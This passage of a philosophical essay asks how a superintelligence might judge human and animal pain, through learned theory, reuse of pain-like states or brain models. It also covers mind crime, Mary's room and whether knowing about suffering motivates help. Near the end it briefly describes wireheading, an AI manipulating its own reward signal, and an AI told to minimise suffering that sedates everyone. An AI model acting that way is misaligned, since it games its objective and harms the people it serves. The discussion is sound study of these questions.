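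Designers could also give a machine needs of its own. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose machines that keep their internal states within safe limits, as living bodies do with temperature and blood sugar. They think such machines could have an equivalent of feelings and might come to care about what they do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot of this kind would have to sense its internal condition to recognise threats to it. The review *Artificial consciousness* describes an architecture by Minoru Asada that gives a robot a model of the nervous system for pain and an imitation of mirror neurons, which are meant to make it catch distress from others.

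Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that AI should be vulnerable in this way for safety, because giving machines only the cognitive side of empathy, or the outward show of it, promotes sociopathic behaviour. This claim is about how such machines would act, and doesn't imply that vulnerable machines would judge pain more accurately. A robot that minds torn skin and a low battery can draw on its own states to model another robot's torn skin, but perhaps very little to model a person's migraine.

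A small experiment shows how far likeness can take a machine. In Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, one simulated agent can get food, and its partner can't. Each has an energy level and an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produces from that level. The agent can see its partner's expression but not its energy. It therefore practises on itself, adjusting a decoder to reduce the average of

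(decoded energy − actual energy)²

over its own expressions and energy levels. Then it applies the decoder to its partner. Agents that used trained decoders, and that had a reason to care about the answer, learned to keep their partners fed.

The decoder transfers from one agent to the other because identical networks produce their expressions. Yoshida and Man state this assumption and compare it to the similarity between animals of one species. If the partner's network were different, the decoder would still give an answer, but it could be badly wrong. A theory-theorist could also describe the decoder as a generalisation the agent learned from its own case and extended to another, much as a child scientist might.

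| How people built the system | Route it favours | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human writing and scientific data, with no pain-like states | Learned theory | Errors and gaps in the data, especially about animals |
| Software copy of a human brain | Reuse for people, theory for everyone else | Egocentric errors |
| Machine with a vulnerable body and its own needs | Reuse for machines of similar build | Its damage signals may be unlike human pain |
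| Vast computing power and detailed brain scans | Brain model | It must still identify the pain, and the model may suffer |

A real system could combine these routes, but a superintelligence with many kinds of patient seems most likely to rely mainly on a learned theory. Such a theory covers the finger, the heel and the octopus, and the other two routes need some of it anyway. The system might add a brain model for a patient whose behaviour reveals little, such as someone under a muscle relaxant. Reuse would be the most likely route only if the system's designers had started from a human brain or deliberately built in something like pain.

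### Gordon's argument about other subjects

Gordon would object that having the theory isn't enough to represent someone as being in pain. If seeing something as having a mind means seeing it as another "I", in whose place one could imagine oneself, then a being that can't imagine this can't see anyone as having a mind.

One might reply that we can imagine ourselves in the place of almost anything, even a suspension bridge, without thinking that it has a mind. Gordon answers that we can also fancifully represent a bridge as having a mind, so imagining ourselves in a thing's place still goes together with representing it as having a mind. This seems right as far as it goes. When we imagine being the bridge in a children's story, we also imagine that it gets tired.

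Even if the argument succeeds, it requires less than it seems to. A superintelligence might be able to reason from a patient's point of view without any machinery for pain. It could take on his beliefs and wishes, work out what to do next, and ask what it would want if it had his hand and his fear of needles. That looks like a way of imagining oneself in his place. If Gordon insists that the system must also imagine the pain, he needs a further reason to think that a subject's pain can't be represented any other way.

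The octopus makes it harder to defend the requirement that one must imagine a creature's experience to represent it as a subject. Most people who believe that octopuses suffer have almost no idea what it would be like to have eight arms that can recoil without input from the brain. They may try to imagine it, but their judgement rests on experiments, and the attempt adds nothing to it. If such a poor attempt is enough to represent the octopus as a subject, a superintelligence could probably manage one too. If it isn't enough, most of these people don't represent octopuses as subjects either, although they seem to worry about them.

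Suppose the hospital's system works from a theory of internal states without representing those states as belonging to a subject, and it still orders more morphine for the right patients at the right times. Gordon can say that the system lacks our concept of pain, but that alone doesn't show that its judgements about who needs morphine will be worse.

### What Mary didn't know about other people

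Another objection is that even if the system can think about subjects, it would still be missing something about their pain. In Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, from "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) and "What Mary Didn't Know" (1986), a scientist called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the physical facts about colour and colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that complete physical knowledge leaves out some facts about experience.

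A superintelligence that had never been in pain would be like Mary in her room. It might know everything that happens in the man's finger, spinal cord and brain without knowing what it is like for him. In the later paper, Jackson stressed that Mary's discovery is also about other people, because she realises how poor her idea of their experience had been. If he was right, the superintelligence would be missing a fact about every pain it attributed.

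David Lewis answered in "What Experience Teaches" (1988) that Mary gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise seeing red, but learns no new fact. Similarly, someone who knows all the physics of cycling may still fall off a bicycle, and nobody thinks he discovers a fact that the physics left out when he learns to ride. On this view, a superintelligence without pain would know everything about the man's pain but would lack a skill.

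Lewis thought that experience was the best way to gain such skills but not the only possible one, because a precise enough change to the brain could have the same effect. People can't make such a change to themselves, but a superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own workings and give itself the ability to imagine pain, perhaps by building the machinery that reuse requires.

Earl Conee later objected that knowing what an experience is like isn't the same as being able to imagine it. Someone with no visual imagination surely knows what red looks like while she stares at a red wall, even though she couldn't picture it a minute later. This is a good objection to Lewis's account of imagination, though he could fall back on her ability to recognise the colour. Jackson eventually gave up the conclusion that physical knowledge leaves facts out, but other philosophers still debate it.

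A superintelligence could attribute pain even if philosophers never settle whether Mary, the colour scientist raised in a black-and-white room, learns something new when she first sees red. Before she leaves the room, she can know that a man looking at a tomato is seeing red, how bright it looks to him compared with a brick, and whether he is colour-blind. At most, she doesn't know what seeing red is like. In the same way, a superintelligence could know that the man is in pain, that the pain is worse than his last toothache, and that a nerve block would stop it. People born unable to feel pain can already make some judgements of this kind.

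The argument assumes that Mary's physical knowledge is complete, but a real system's knowledge would have gaps, and being able to imagine pain might help to fill them. Suppose nobody has ever described the effect of a new nerve poison. Someone who has felt burning and cramp might guess from a few signs what the combination would be like, and get closer than a theory with no data on the poison. If so, we should expect a system that can't imagine pain to be somewhat less accurate in unfamiliar cases, and researchers could measure the loss by comparing its predictions with later reports.

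"Full understanding" might mean more than accurate attribution, but people mean different things by it. If it means knowing what the pain is like, then on Jackson's early view a system that has never felt pain lacks that knowledge, while on Lewis's view it lacks only an ability. If it means appreciating why the pain matters to the man, the system might know that he would give up a month's wages to be rid of it, but whether that is enough is debatable. If it means being moved by the pain, accurate attribution doesn't settle whether the system is moved.

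Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, discuss the psychologist Anat Perry's claim that AI will never know how it feels to be human. They reply that we shouldn't judge what artificial empathy could be by today's systems. This seems fair, since Perry's "never" also covers brain emulations and robots with needs of their own. But their reply shows only that the failings of present systems don't rule out such a system knowing how it feels to be human.

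### Suffering inside the model

If a brain model reproduces whatever makes the man suffer, the model might suffer too. The other routes mostly avoid this moral problem, which Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them.

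Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on an AI safety website, explains how a system could create people inside its models without anyone intending it. A system that predicts people has a reason to improve its models of them, and the best models may be detailed enough to be people. A companion page compares these models with models of an aeroplane. A rough model may include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but one good enough for engineers has to calculate the flow of air over the wings. As the predictions get finer, according to Arbital, the calculation may look more and more like the plane flying.

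The worry is particularly serious for pain. Someone modeling a man to predict how he will vote can leave out most of what happens when he hurts himself, but to find out exactly how much his finger hurts, she has to include the processes that make it hurt, which are the ones she would least want to reproduce.

The pain would belong to the modelled person. The superintelligence might feel nothing, and it might not notice that anyone was suffering. It could also cause suffering on a very large scale. If it tried 1,000 combinations of painkillers on a model of each of a million patients, it would run a billion modelled surgeries, and the modelled patients would suffer in those where the drugs didn't work.

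Whether any of this is possible depends on what consciousness is. Bostrom (2003) wrote that simulated people would be conscious if the simulations were fine-grained enough and a widely accepted position in the philosophy of mind was correct. According to an article in Times Higher Education, he conflates two claims: that a mind needn't be made of neurons, and that consciousness is a kind of software. A being made of silicon might be conscious because of how it is physically built, in which case running the right program on an ordinary computer wouldn't be enough.

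The two sides dispute whether a simulated pain is like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, or like a simulated calculator, which really does add. The possibility that a model of pain would itself suffer is therefore hard to dismiss. The model also needn't be an exact copy of anyone. Arbital points out that it would be enough for the model to be a person, even if it isn't the same person as the patient.

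An efficient system might avoid the problem by never modelling one definite person. It could work with probabilities over many possible patients, as the invented table for the passer-by did with levels of pain, and such a calculation looks less like anyone's brain. Arbital accepts this possibility but notes that even an efficient model might contain enough person-like computation to be conscious.

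Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a test called a nonperson predicate, which would classify a program as either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test could be overcautious as long as it never cleared a program that was a person. It would have to clear some programs complex enough to be useful for predicting people, and it could not run a program that was a person to check it. Nobody knows how to write such a test.

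In the comments on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about how hard this would be. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might have to model people in detail just to learn which models they would object to. Christiano replies that a fairly basic grasp of a person's views would be enough to avoid the worst cases. The AI could see that the person would dislike being simulated, and could ask him about doubtful cases. Christiano's suggestion looks workable for the hospital. The system can estimate the man's pain from a theory, and run a detailed model of his brain only if someone decides the extra accuracy is worth the risk.

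Reuse carries its own risk, because any suffering would be the superintelligence's. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because the machines might suffer. Christov-Moore and colleagues' recommendation to make AI vulnerable faces the same objection. A learned theory seems the least dangerous of the three, since it can include the fact that crushed fingers are agonising without anything having to feel that agony.

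### From knowing about pain to wanting to stop it

If a superintelligence judges suffering accurately by inference, without resonance, the judgement gives it no unpleasant feeling to get rid of. Understanding suffering doesn't guarantee a desire to reduce it, since a torturer also needs to know how much his victim is suffering. *Superintelligence 12* quotes Steven Pinker's remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker was arguing that intelligent machines needn't want to dominate us, but his point applies equally to wanting to help.

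Yoshida and Man's agents illustrate the gap. In the simplest version of their experiment, each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step the agent with food either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's to high. Without food, high energy falls to low with a probability of 0.1. Each agent has a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from the state it needs, and low energy adds about 2.94 to it. In the coupled condition, the agent tries to reduce

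D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

with w set at 0.5.

Suppose the agent's own energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food gives the agent a 10% risk of low energy, which adds about 0.29 to the total drive. With w at 0.5, passing also removes about 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, for the partner's drive, so it is clearly better. If w is zero, passing still adds 0.29 and removes nothing. An agent that looks one step ahead switches to passing when w reaches 0.1.

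Agents that could observe their partner's state but weren't coupled to it didn't learn to share food. Agents that were coupled to their partner's state but couldn't observe it passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. Agents with both coupling and observation passed food more selectively, when the partner was low.

The version with decoders is closer to pain attribution. On a small grid where the agent had to carry food to its partner, pairs survived for an average of 342 steps when the agent received its decoded estimate of the partner's state only as information. When the estimate also affected the agent's drive, they survived for 2,812. So even reuse doesn't guarantee help, since the uncoupled agent used its own case to read its partner's state and still let the partner starve.

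Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, got a similar result with a simpler agent that he could inspect completely. The partner's need had no effect on the agent's behaviour until it fed into the agent's self-regulation. In a one-step task, the agent began to give its food away when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. Just above that strength, the agent ended with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The helping stopped when Sanyal gave the coupling incorrect information about the partner, so the agent needed accurate information as well as coupling. In a longer task with higher energy costs, no coupling strength that he tried saved the partner.

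These experiments don't prove that knowledge alone can never motivate an agent. Sanyal says that without the coupling, the partner's state had no way to affect his agent's choices, so the result follows from the design. Coupling probably doesn't have to involve feeling either. Yoshida and Man's equation would describe an agent pained by its partner's hunger just as well as one that simply wants its partner fed. Designers could therefore directly give a superintelligence the goal of reducing suffering, and it would then act more like the nurse than the mother.

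Felt aversion isn't entirely reliable as a motive either. Someone upset by the sight of a beggar can relieve the feeling by giving him money or by crossing the road. *Superintelligence 12* describes a similar danger, wireheading, in which an AI meant to maximise a reward signal manipulates the signal instead. A superintelligence that minded other people's pain only because it felt that pain too could switch off the feeling instead of helping. A direct goal can also go wrong, since a system told to minimise suffering might sedate everybody.

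A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, may hope that neither arrangement is needed. Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that pain is bad whoever has it, and that anyone therefore has a reason to want it to stop. The realist adds that any rational agent who fully grasps this reason will be motivated by it. A superintelligence would presumably grasp it sooner than we would. If the added premise is true, its accurate knowledge of suffering would eventually lead it to help.

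This is somewhat plausible. Someone who holds her hand in a flame and feels that the pain is bad needs no further reason to move. But she experiences the badness and the aversion together in one feeling, while the superintelligence has supposedly worked out the man's pain without feeling anything. Patients with pain asymbolia show that someone can identify even her own pain and hardly mind it.

The realist could answer that someone who isn't moved hasn't fully grasped how bad pain is. That may be so, but then grasping the badness takes more than judging accurately who is in pain and how much. If it requires having felt pain, a superintelligence that relies on theory hasn't fully grasped it. If reasoning is enough, the realist has to explain why concluding that something is bad must move a system with no prior concern for anyone.

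Not all moral realists accept that a superintelligence that knows pain is bad must be motivated to prevent it. David Brink thinks that a person can recognise what morality requires and not be motivated to do it. Bostrom claims more generally that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The realist can call a superintelligence irrational if it knows that pain is bad and does nothing, but it could still be extremely good at predicting which of its patients will scream.
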